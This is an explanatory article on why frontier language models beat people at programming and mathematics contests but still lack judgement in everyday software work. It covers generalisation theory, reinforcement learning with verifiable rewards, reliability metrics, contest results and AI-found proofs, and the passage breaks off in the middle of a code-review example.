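# Why frontier language models can win competitions and still lack judgement in practice

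## What it means for a language model to generalise badly

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it on a finite set of text and practice tasks, and people then use it for requests that were not in that set. Generalisation is how well what the model learned carries over to cases outside its training.

Frontier models, the strongest current systems, beat the best human contestants at programming and mathematics. They can also write code that a project's maintainers reject, pick weak research directions and fail questions that a child could answer. Many observers attribute this uneven record to bad generalisation, but the phrase covers several different faults.

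In the November 2025 podcast episode *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever that models seem smarter than their economic impact would imply. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, left in 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed and gave an example from programming with an AI assistant. A user asks the model to fix a bug. The model apologises, makes the fix and introduces a second bug. When the user points out the second bug, the model apologises again and brings back the first, and the two can keep alternating. Sutskever was not sure how a system that passes very hard tests could do this. He guessed that training by reward makes models too single-minded, or that developers choose training tasks with the published tests in mind.

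Patel asked why becoming superhuman at coding competitions should not also make a model "a more tasteful programmer more generally". Taste here is judgement about quality, such as knowing which design suits a codebase, which module a change belongs in and what to leave alone. More broadly, judgement means choosing well when the goal is partly unstated and feedback is slow, hard to get or disputed. Patel saw two possible responses. Developers could accept that models get good only at what they practise and add practice tasks that reward good design, or they could look for a way of training in which practice at one thing improves others.

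Sutskever answered by comparing two students. One wants to become the best competitive programmer, practises for 10,000 hours, memorises the techniques and ends up among the best. Another thinks contests are cool, practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does really well. Patel expected the 100-hour student to have the better career. Sutskever agreed, and said that models are a more extreme version of the 10,000-hour student, because developers gather every contest problem ever set and then generate variations.

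The analogy changes two things at once, because the students differ both in their hours of practice and in what they brought to it. It is hard to believe that another 9,900 hours would have made the quick student a worse engineer. Getting so far with so little practice predicts the better career. Patel asked what the quick student had been doing before the 100 hours, and Sutskever replied that such people have "it", and that he had known one as an undergraduate. This leaves the difference unexplained, and neither the story nor the example of the alternating bugs is a measurement. Sutskever said that the field does not yet understand what it means by the disconnect between test scores and real-world performance.

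### Error on familiar and unfamiliar cases

Statistical learning theory offers a more exact vocabulary. Call the training distribution $P$: the range of cases, with their frequencies, that supplies the training examples. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ an input, $y$ the right answer and $\ell$ a loss, for instance 0 for a correct output and 1 for a wrong one. The expected error on the training distribution is

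$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

If users bring cases from some other distribution $Q$, the error that matters to them is

$$R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

Neither number is the one that developers see during training, which is the average loss $\hat R_n(f)$ over the $n$ examples they happened to use. The distance between that average and the error in use splits into two parts:

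$$R_Q(f)-\hat R_n(f)=\big(R_P(f)-\hat R_n(f)\big)+\big(R_Q(f)-R_P(f)\big).$$

Suppose a model errs on 2% of the contest problems it practised, 5% of fresh contest problems, and 40% of maintenance requests in a company's codebase. The gap between practised and fresh problems is 3 percentage points and would shrink with more practice problems. The gap between fresh problems and maintenance requests is 35 points, and more contest problems might not reduce it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, distinguishes the same two gaps. Classical theory bounds the first. The second depends on where people deploy the model, as when a medical model moves to another hospital or a language model has to work with new laws, tools and programming interfaces. Low error on the training distribution $P$ does not guarantee low error on every deployment distribution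 $Q$, because such a guarantee requires some relation between the two.

If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the second bracket cannot exceed the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of cases. The bracket can be smaller than this. A correct sorting program has zero error on any list of numbers, however unlike the lists its author tried, because its rule holds everywhere. A new distribution increases the error when the learned rule was right only for the old one. The two brackets can also move in opposite directions. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that as the training data got harder, the gap on the training distribution rose while the gap on the shifted one fell.

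That paper uses "generalization gap" only for the first bracket, whereas *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), a study of training on logic puzzles, uses it for accuracy inside the training distribution minus accuracy outside it. Cases are out of distribution when they differ systematically from the training distribution, so "out of distribution" always needs a reference point. For programming, *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) uses mainstream languages as that reference point and compares models' results in them with their results in esoteric languages, which are deliberately odd and which few people write.

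A model's score on one such test does not reliably indicate its scores on others. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) tracked two open model families, OLMo2 and OPT, through further training and scored them on several out-of-distribution test sets. After controlling for performance on the training domain, it found that whether doing well on one set went with doing well or badly on another depended on the model. These are not frontier models, so the result may not carry over, but it is a reason to ask "on which $Q$?" whenever someone says that a model generalises badly. Testing Sutskever's claim that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" would also require measuring the same gap in people, and nobody has a list of the cases on which a person trained.

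### Sensitivity, transfer and sample efficiency

People often conflate three claims when they say a model "generalises badly". The model may be sensitive to small changes, so that it can repair a function but fails on the same function after someone renames the variables. Its skills may transfer weakly, so that training on contest problems raises its contest score but doesn't make it better at deciding which module should hold a new feature. Or it may have poor sample efficiency, needing thousands of graded exercises to master an in-house framework that a new colleague picks up in a week.

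In the notation above, sensitivity is a large $R_Q-R_P$ even though $Q$ is a trivial variation on $P$. Transfer is the change in performance on one kind of task that training on another kind causes. For tasks $A$ and $B$,

$$T_{A\to B}=R_B(f_{\text{before}})-R_B(f_{\text{after training on }A}),$$

which is positive when practice at $A$ reduces errors at $B$ and negative when it does harm. Sample efficiency concerns how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, that is, how small $n$ can be before $R_P$ falls below some threshold.

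A model can fail on one of these and not on another. One model may be unaffected by renaming, but only after its developers trained it on millions of renamed and reworded variants. Another might learn a new library from a page of documentation and still make mistakes when variable names change. A model with no transfer from contests to design can still be good at design if its developers trained it on design directly, so a poor result in real work does not by itself show that transfer failed.

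Patel's question about the tasteful programmer concerns transfer, while the two students differ chiefly in sample efficiency. The alternating bugs fit neither description well. They look more like a failure to keep meeting two requirements at once within a single conversation. In the same interview, Patel distinguished between how much data a model needs and how hard it is to teach the model what one wants. A mentor shows a junior researcher some code and a way of thinking, and the junior picks it up without a scored exercise for every step. Sutskever added that people are far more robust than models. Both men suspected that these differences have a common cause, but measuring one of these properties does not measure the others. François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, as *EsoLang-Bench* notes, are meant to measure how efficiently a system acquires a skill on unfamiliar abstract problems, which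 a contest ranking does not measure.

### The stages of training

Talk of "the" training distribution simplifies matters, because developers train a frontier model in stages and each stage has its own. In pretraining the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Writing $\pi_\theta$ for the model with adjustable parameters $\theta$, the developers minimise

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

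the total surprise at each actual token given the ones before it. The text includes contest problems with their solutions, and also arguments over code review, bad advice and much else.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model still predicts tokens, but the text now consists of example answers to requests, so it learns to imitate them. This method is limited because someone has to write or select good answers. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

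For most requests, no program can tell a good answer from a bad one, so developers collect human preferences between pairs of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores whole answers in place of a person. Developers can do without a reward model where a program, called a verifier, can check the answer, for example by running a test suite or comparing a number with the known result. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training on a verifier's results. It kept the existing objective, replaced the reward model with a verification function, and ran this stage after the training on preferences. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, lists as advantages that RLVR removes the reward-model stage and avoids the cost and subjectivity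 of human comparisons. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), modern pipelines differ mainly in where the rewards come from and how the optimisation proceeds.

The RLVR objective, in the form that Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026), in *DéjàQ*, give, with the average over prompts written out, is to maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_0,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_0}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

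Here $P_0$ is the distribution of practice prompts, $y$ is an answer the model generates, and $r(x,y)$ is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. The second term penalises drift from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. Some recipes drop the penalty.

In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the model attempts each problem several times, and training favours the attempts that scored above the group's average. If all the attempts pass or all of them fail, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Röpke and colleagues measure how much the model can learn from a problem by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the model solves it. This is highest when $p$ is one half.

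A training environment consists of prompts, tools and scoring rules, and developers have to choose which environments to build. They hardly had to choose data for pretraining, as Sutskever observed, because the answer was to use everything. A request can therefore closely resemble the pretraining data but be very different from anything in the training environments. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a request resembles either, because the leading developers do not publish their training data.

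Theory can say something firm about $J$, within limits. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved a guarantee of the PAC-Bayes type, a family of results that penalise a trained model for the complexity of what it learned. Suppose the developers draw $m$ prompts from $P_0$ and sample $n$ answers to each. Let $\mathcal R(h)$ be the expected reward over all of $P_0$ after a parameter update $h$, and $\hat R_{m,n}(h)$ the average observed reward. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

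$$\mathcal R(h)\;\ge\;\hat R_{m,n}(h)-\Delta\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac1n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C(h)\log 2+2\log C(h)+\log(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the range of the reward and $C(h)$ the size of the update in bits after compression. More prompts tighten the bound, and a larger update loosens it. To keep $C(h)$ small they trained one model by RLVR, used it to teach a copy with very few adjustable numbers, and rounded those numbers coarsely. For a model of four billion parameters the guaranteed accuracy came out 9 to 51% above that of the untrained base model in four domains, and within 6 to 11% of the accuracy actually observed.

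This is good evidence that models trained with RLVR do more than memorise their practice set. But every term in the bounds refers to prompts from $P_0$. In programming, $P_0$ was a pool of about 505,000 tasks with unit tests, and the guarantee covers further tasks from that pool but not a maintainer's opinion of the code. Zhu and colleagues state that the bounds fail under a change of domain unless someone has labelled data from the new domain, which requires testing the model there.

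### One success in k attempts, or k in a row

Models choose tokens partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. A score then depends on how many tries the evaluator allows and what counts as success. Let $p$ be the chance that a single attempt at a given task succeeds. If the attempts are independent, then for that task

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k,\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k=p^k.$$

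The first is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and the second, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all of them do. The two are equal when $k=1$. With $p=0.7$ and $k=5$, they are 99.8% and 16.8%, so the same model can look nearly perfect or quite unreliable depending on the measure.

A benchmark score is an average over tasks, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) points out that it matters whether the averaging comes before or after the other calculations. Suppose a model always solves one task and never solves another. If we calculate the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts for each task and then average, we get 50% at every $k$, and the same is true for the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed. If we instead average the success rates first and put $p=0.5$ into the formulas, we get 96.9%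 and 3.1% at $k=5$, and both are wrong.

Evaluators do not know $p$ either. They run a task $n$ times, count $c$ successes and compute

$$\text{pass@}k\approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k\approx\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which are the shares of all possible sets of $k$ runs that contain at least one success, or nothing but successes. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains why the simpler course of putting $c/n$ in place of $p$ will not do: it underestimates pass@k on average. For pass^k it errs upwards. With 5 successes in 10 runs and $k=5$, the proper estimate of pass^k is 1 in 252, or 0.4%, against 3.1% from the shortcut.

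*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests models on simulated customer service, where a model has to change the right records while following company policy. It introduced pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. When retrying is easy and unit tests can pick out the good attempt, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, describes what the user ends up with. But a customer who needs a flight rebooked gets only one attempt. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single try, and its pass^8 was about 25%.

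Later models show the same spread. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several systems ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, with 20 attempts at each.

| Model | Tasks | k | pass@1 | pass@k | pass^k |
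|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | Software issues | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | Software issues | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Business tasks | 20 | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

In the last row, Qwen3.8-27B solved about 11% of the tasks on every run, about 11% on none, and the remaining 78% or so on only some runs. The strongest model in that study, Claude Opus 5, was much more consistent, solving 66.5% of the tasks on a single attempt and 47.5% on all twenty.

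Unreliability of this kind differs from bad generalisation, because the task stays the same from run to run and so the distribution doesn't change. In both customer-facing benchmarks, though, another program plays the user and its wording can vary, so a low pass^k may partly reflect sensitivity to small changes. Measuring success over different numbers of attempts also helps to show what training altered. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on these business tasks. Single-attempt success rose in all five business areas (in banking support, for example, from 47.9% to 62.4%), but at 5 and at 20 attempts the two versions were statistically indistinguishable. The training seems to have made the model more dependable mainly on tasks it could already solve occasionally. Small differences between scores deserve caution in any case, because Bjarnason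 and colleagues found that the result of a single full run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen.

### Where "jagged" comes from

Jaggedness is the uneven profile of a model that is very strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find easier. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) introduced the metaphor and reported an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some using GPT-4 and others working unaided. On 18 tasks within the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work more than 40% higher in quality. On a task the researchers chose to lie outside those abilities, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer. The "jagged technological frontier" is the boundary between tasks within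 the model's abilities and tasks outside them, and it does not follow how difficult people think the tasks are. The experiment measured people working with a model, so the 19 points include the consultants' misplaced trust as well as the model's error.

The phrase "jagged intelligence" comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, who posted it on 25 July 2024 to describe how models can solve complex mathematical problems and still get wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is bigger. *Phrase*, O'Toole's (2026) note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reports that Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, replied three minutes later with a link to that paper, and that Karpathy conceded he might have come across the term before. The two usages differ a little, since Karpathy's describes the model alone.

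Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, turned the image into a number. For each task $i$ they take the model's score $x_i$, subtract the human mean and divide by the human standard deviation, and cap the result at some limit such as 3 in either direction. With $z_i'$ for the capped score and $\bar z'$ for its mean over $N$ tasks, the jaggedness index is

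$$J_{\text{jag}}=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i'-\bar z')^2}.$$

A model that is equally far above or below people on every task scores 0 on the jaggedness index. In the worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro stood 1.99 standard deviations above the human mean in competition mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, improved on both, but more on the puzzles, and the index fell to 0.91. Two tasks are far too few to establish a trend, and the result depends largely on which tasks are chosen. The definition does make explicit that jaggedness is relative to people, whose abilities are uneven too. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* attributes the surprise to our habit of inferring similar skills from one skill, which often works for people but not for these models.

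The word "jagged" describes an uneven profile of competence but doesn't explain its cause. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) calls the pattern "easy to observe and hard to explain", because in a large system researchers rarely know which intermediate quantities a task requires or whether the network computes them. The study therefore used a small artificial task with two known layers, in which the lower layer adds up records into five sums. A network trained on the upper layer learned a patchy version of the lower one. The parts that the upper layer needed became easier to read out of the network, and the rest became harder to read out. This patchiness explained some of the network's failures but not all of them.

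## How models came to beat people at competitions

Frontier models' abilities are uneven, and they are strongest in programming and mathematics contests, partly because of how contest problems are set up. A programming problem, for example, comes with a complete statement that defines the input, the required output and the largest case the program must handle. The contestant starts with no existing code. A judging program runs the submission on hidden test cases under a time limit, and once the submission passes, nobody has to use or maintain it.

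*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two best-known student competitions score differently. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school pupils, sets six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem has subtasks with easier limits, so a slow but correct program earns some of the points, and contestants may submit up to 50 times per problem. At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three share one computer for five hours. A team gets credit for a problem only when its program passes every hidden test, and each wrong submission before that adds 20 minutes of penalty time, which is used to break ties.

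### One problem, from statement to verdict

In a short contest-style problem, a program receives a list of whole numbers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and a target $k$, and must count the unbroken stretches of the list that add up to $k$. The list has at most 200,000 numbers, each between $-10^9$ and $10^9$, and the program has two seconds to run. For the list 2, −1, 1, 2 and the target 2, the answer is 4.

A working programmer might face a similar problem when the accounts department asks for the transactions behind a 40-euro discrepancy. Before writing any code, the programmer has to ask questions that the contest statement already answers: whether those transactions would be next to each other in the ledger, whether pending refunds count, and whether the accountants want a number or a list to check by hand.

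The obvious method is to try every start and every end, but 200,000 numbers have about 20 billion stretches, far too many to check in two seconds. The contestant can therefore infer from the size limit that a faster method exists and that the task is to find it. An office ledger with 300 transactions a day has only 45,150 stretches, so the slow program is probably the better choice there because it is easier to read, but the programmer has to work that out without such a hint.

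The faster method uses running totals. Let $S_0=0$ and $S_j=a_1+\dots+a_j$. The stretch from position $i+1$ to position $j$ adds up to $S_j-S_i$, which equals $k$ exactly when $S_i=S_j-k$. One pass through the list is enough if the program remembers how often each total has occurred:

```
seen = {0: 1}
total = answer = 0
for a in numbers:
    total += a
    answer += seen.get(total - k, 0)
    seen[total] = seen.get(total, 0) + 1
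print(answer)
```

In the example, the running totals are 2, 1, 2 and 4, and the four steps add 1, 0, 1 and 2 to the answer. The hidden tests probably include a case with 200,000 zeros and a target of zero, where the answer is 20,000,100,000 and overflows an ordinary 32-bit integer in a language such as C++. They will not include a row imported twice or an amount with a misplaced comma, because the problem statement guarantees clean input.

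The contestant's work ends when the judge accepts the submission. The office programmer would still have to decide which module the function belongs in, whether an existing report already does the job, and whether a tool that returns thousands of coincidental matches helps anyone. Maintainers' verdicts on model-written code measure some of these decisions. Contestants still have to discover the method, which nearly everyone fails to do on hard problems.

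### The results of 2025 and 2026

| Contest | System | Result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | OpenAI | 5 of 6 problems | 6 of 6 |
| AtCoder finals, heuristic, 2025 | OpenAI | 1.65 trillion points | 1.81 trillion points |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI | 533.29 of 600 | 591.23 |
| ICPC World Finals, September 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 |
| ICPC World Finals, September 2025 | Google DeepMind | 10 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 |
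| AtCoder finals, algorithm, July 2026 | OpenAI | 5 of 5 problems | at most 3 of 5 |
| Mathematical Olympiad, July 2026 | Huawei; Xiaohongshu | 100% | 100% |
| IOI, August 2026 | NVIDIA | 535.4 of 600 | 498.27 |

The models competed under varying conditions. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, according to the announcement quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. The same core model led the group of general-purpose models that OpenAI entered in the online track of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The Decoder reported that OpenAI's entry kept to the human limits on time and submissions and finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants. Wizwand's *Competitive Programming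 on IOI 2025* lists the scores.

For the ICPC finals, OpenAI used GPT-5 and an experimental model to generate solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. They solved eleven problems on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth. The models could compile and run code but had no internet access, according to Willison (2025). Google's system, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, started ten minutes after the teams and solved eight problems in 45 minutes. Lin and Cheng (2025) report in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that several copies each proposed a solution, ran tests and used all the attempts to revise their work. The ICPC confirmed the submitted solutions but did not validate the system that produced them. Neither company's account includes how much computation was used.

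In the summer of 2025, people were still ahead of models in open-ended optimisation. Przemysław Dębiak beat OpenAI's model by about 9.5% after ten hours in the heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, where programs compete for the highest score on a task with no known best answer, as GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) reported. A Sakana AI agent that used several frontier models later won a four-hour AtCoder contest of the same type against 804 people. At the 2026 finals, the organisers chose a heuristic problem meant to favour humans, but OpenAI's system won. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days of work to close the gap. The system also won the algorithm division, where it solved two problems that none of the 12 finalists solved, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a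 world coding competition* (2026). The 2026 match was an exhibition at an event that OpenAI sponsored, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* noted.

At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, seven of 666 contestants got perfect scores. Huawei and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu announced that their models, which received the problems after the human exam, also got perfect scores. Xiaohongshu said that the organisers graded the answers and that the rules forbade human help during the test. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) also mentions an investor who gave the problems to four other models and said they all got perfect scores.

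### Search and selection at answer time

The NVIDIA result at the 2026 IOI is the best documented. Ficek and colleagues ran their model, Ultra-CC, during the contest, before the problems were public. They kept to the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, but the run was unofficial and unsupervised and used up to 760 GPUs.

The procedure has five rounds for each problem. In each of the first four, the model writes up to 200 candidate programs. The system compiles them, groups similar ones together, and submits ten that differ as much as possible. The judge's subtask scores and the most useful earlier programs then go into the prompt for the next round. In the last round, the model writes 1,000 candidates and generators for test inputs. The system runs every candidate on 100 of these inputs, and a scoring script written by the model picks the final ten. In total, the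 model writes up to 1,800 candidates per problem, and the system submits 50.

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, shows why this helps. Suppose a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts. There is an 87% chance that at least one of 200 independent drafts is right, but only about a 10% chance that ten drafts picked at random include a right one. Success therefore depends heavily on finding a good draft before submitting. The team even compressed the model to generate drafts 3.7 times as fast, accepting a drop in its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%.

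On the 2025 IOI, whose gold threshold was 438.3 points, an earlier version of Ultra-CC scored 304 with a single attempt per problem and 502 after five rounds. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also shows that a medal can depend on how many answers a model may generate. Its much smaller model scored 439.28 points, barely gold, within 2,000 generations and 507.66 within 5,000. Scores also vary by chance. When Ficek and colleagues repeated the 2026 contest five times with their standard procedure, the scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the worst run would have finished just behind the best human. They describe their result as a comparison of systems with equal time and submission limits but unequal resources.

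Human contestants also revise after a failed submission, but they don't write 1,800 drafts. Models may already be able to solve some very hard problems without so many attempts. 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026) describes an informal test on a problem from a Codeforces contest held on 21 November 2026. The two-hour contest had seven problems, and only one of 519 contestants solved this one, after almost 110 minutes. Five days later, the testers gave it to three commercial models in a single prompt, with no internet access or follow-up. GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program after 12.5 minutes and Gemini 4 Neon after 15.5. Both programs matched a brute-force solution on small cases and each other on large ones, but the testers did not use the official judge. Claude Opus 5.5 returned a command to test its conjecture by brute force, which it could not run because the testers had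 switched off its tools, so its failure is weak evidence about the model's ability.

### Why the format suits training

Contest organisers have been producing training material for decades. Ficek and colleagues collected 22,000 problems from 16 families of competitions and from online platforms, most with test cases and reference solutions. They could also check the material automatically, by keeping only problems for which known correct programs passed the tests and known wrong ones failed.

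Multiplying it was cheap. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote 1.2 million worked solutions for the smaller of NVIDIA's two models, about 55 per problem on average, with more for the hard ones. Some of these showed how to improve an earlier attempt, which is what the model later has to do between rounds. Reinforcement learning followed on 2,847 problems, with 16 attempts at each and a reward only for full credit. Nobody could assemble 2,847 requests to make a codebase easier to extend and have a program grade 16 attempts at each within minutes. (What such a score does to a model comes later.)

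Most of the improvement from training in this case came from imitation. On the 2025 IOI problems, the smaller model's single-attempt score rose from 130 points to 280 after it imitated the worked solutions, then only to 291 after reinforcement learning. Search then raised the score to 468. The large gain from imitation depends on having a strong teacher, so it does not show that reinforcement learning matters little for frontier models.

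Mathematics fits the pattern less well. A proof in ordinary language has no hidden test set, and people graded the answers at the IMO. But a program can check every step of a proof written in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean.

### Memorised tricks and new ideas

All this practice makes it reasonable to suspect that models only memorise contest tricks. They could not have simply recalled the answers in the 2026 IOI run or the November Codeforces test, because the problems were newer than the training data. It is harder to rule out that they recombine techniques they have already seen. Contest setters draw on a common stock of techniques and always know a solution, so a model that had seen every technique could do very well this way.

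Problem C at the 2025 ICPC finals asked how to open a network of ducts so that a set of reservoirs fills as fast as possible. None of the 139 teams solved it. Gemini's solution gave each reservoir a priority value and used dynamic programming, which builds an answer from the answers to smaller subproblems, to find the best settings for any given priorities. It then used the minimax theorem to turn the problem into a search for the most restrictive priorities. These techniques are all in textbooks that the teams had studied too. The combination could be called a trick, in the same sense that most successful human contest solutions could.

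Research problems are a better test, since nobody designs them around a known technique. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, held a pilot in February 2026 with ten research-level questions and a week to answer them. The companies' internal systems did far better than their public models. The second round, in June, admitted only publicly available models and paid experts to grade the answers. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten problems. The best entry, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six or seven. It was built around the same model but could consult a council of other models when it got stuck. The scores are ranges because some answers were on the border of what a journal would accept with minor revisions.

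These results support both readings. The models were especially good at finding obscure references and repeatedly trying well-worn techniques. In one case, a model carried out a strategy that the problem's authors had thought of but found too tedious to pursue. The models also produced a lot of wrong output that the experts had to sift through. Persistence and a huge memory explain much of this record, but six or seven research problems are far more than one would expect from contest practice alone.

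The open problems solved later in the year are harder to explain in this way. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that no single AI result was yet a world-beating breakthrough. On 20 May, OpenAI announced a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture on unit distances. Quanta Magazine (2026) called it the first historically significant proof from an AI model, and reported that it used ideas from a distant field and that human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. A result on the Jacobian conjecture, an old question about when polynomial maps can be reversed, followed in July, and mathematicians had verified it by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026). On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

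In a unique game, each variable takes one label from a fixed set. Each constraint links two variables and, once one of them has a label, allows exactly one label for the other. If all the constraints can hold together, a labelling that satisfies them is easy to find by picking a label for one variable, following the constraints, and starting again with another label if they clash. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that, with enough labels, it is NP-hard to tell a game in which nearly all the constraints can hold from one in which hardly any can. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that, if the conjecture is true, even slightly beating a standard approximation technique is NP-hard for many optimisation problems.

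Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years and is married to Aaronson, read the paper that night. In messages Aaronson published, Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". Such a code is a redundant way of writing a label so that a few spot checks can catch errors. Earlier work had relied on the long code and the short code, and Moshkovitz said this was neither. Moshkovitz knows the literature well and so was well placed to recognise a borrowed trick. Lean has checked the proof, so its strangeness is not a sign of error.

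Some of the other results went against what experts believed. Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed the unitary synthesis problem, a question about quantum computers, in 2007. The model's answer was the opposite of what most specialists expected, so imitating expert opinion would have led it to the wrong answer. Other results were closer to existing work. Aaronson mentions a lower bound for quantum circuits that colleagues were getting close to proving, and Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone of their own once rumours of the AI proof spread.

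The successes are also selected from a larger set of attempts. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems in August, its researcher Noam Brown said that the company had tried other major problems without success (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many attempts each proof took. One valid proof settles a conjecture however many failed before it, so these results resemble pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) with a very large k, rather than pass^k (success in all k attempts). *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) starts from the contrast between such successes and the failure of models of the same generation on some elementary tasks.

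Even so, one success of this kind is enough to refute the claim that models can only reproduce or lightly rearrange known solutions. There was no existing solution to the Unique Games Conjecture for a model to learn. Models can therefore generalise far beyond known solutions when the question is exact and a correct answer can be recognised. Both conditions held here, because Khot had already posed the question and Lean could check the answer. Lean does not check whether a paper is clearly explained, and Moshkovitz was scathing about the explanation, saying that the citations were often irrelevant, the key claims were scattered through the text, and it was "impossible to read it without AI help".

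## Code that passes its tests but would not be accepted

Automatic software tests can show that a program gives the right output on the cases tested, but not that other people will be able to read, repair or extend it, a limit much like Lean's. In open-source projects, maintainers judge whether others will be able to work with the code. A contributor proposes a patch (a set of changes to the code) in a pull request, and a maintainer either merges it or asks for changes. Language models now contribute as coding agents, which read and edit files and run commands until they have a patch to submit.

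### What maintainers look for

Taste in programming consists mostly of ordinary habits. A good patch follows the project's conventions and uses existing functions instead of duplicating them. It changes little and leaves out code that does nothing. It also keeps the project easy to change later in ways nobody has asked for yet.

Suppose a library's website stores members' email addresses in lower case. The sign-up page does this with an existing function, `normalise_email`, which removes stray spaces and capitals. The login page doesn't use that function, so a member who types Ana@example.org cannot log in. The fault is in a very short function:

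```
def find_member(email):
    return members.get(email)
```

One patch changes a single line:

```
def find_member(email):
    return members.get(normalise_email(email))
```

Another patch replaces that line with seven:

```
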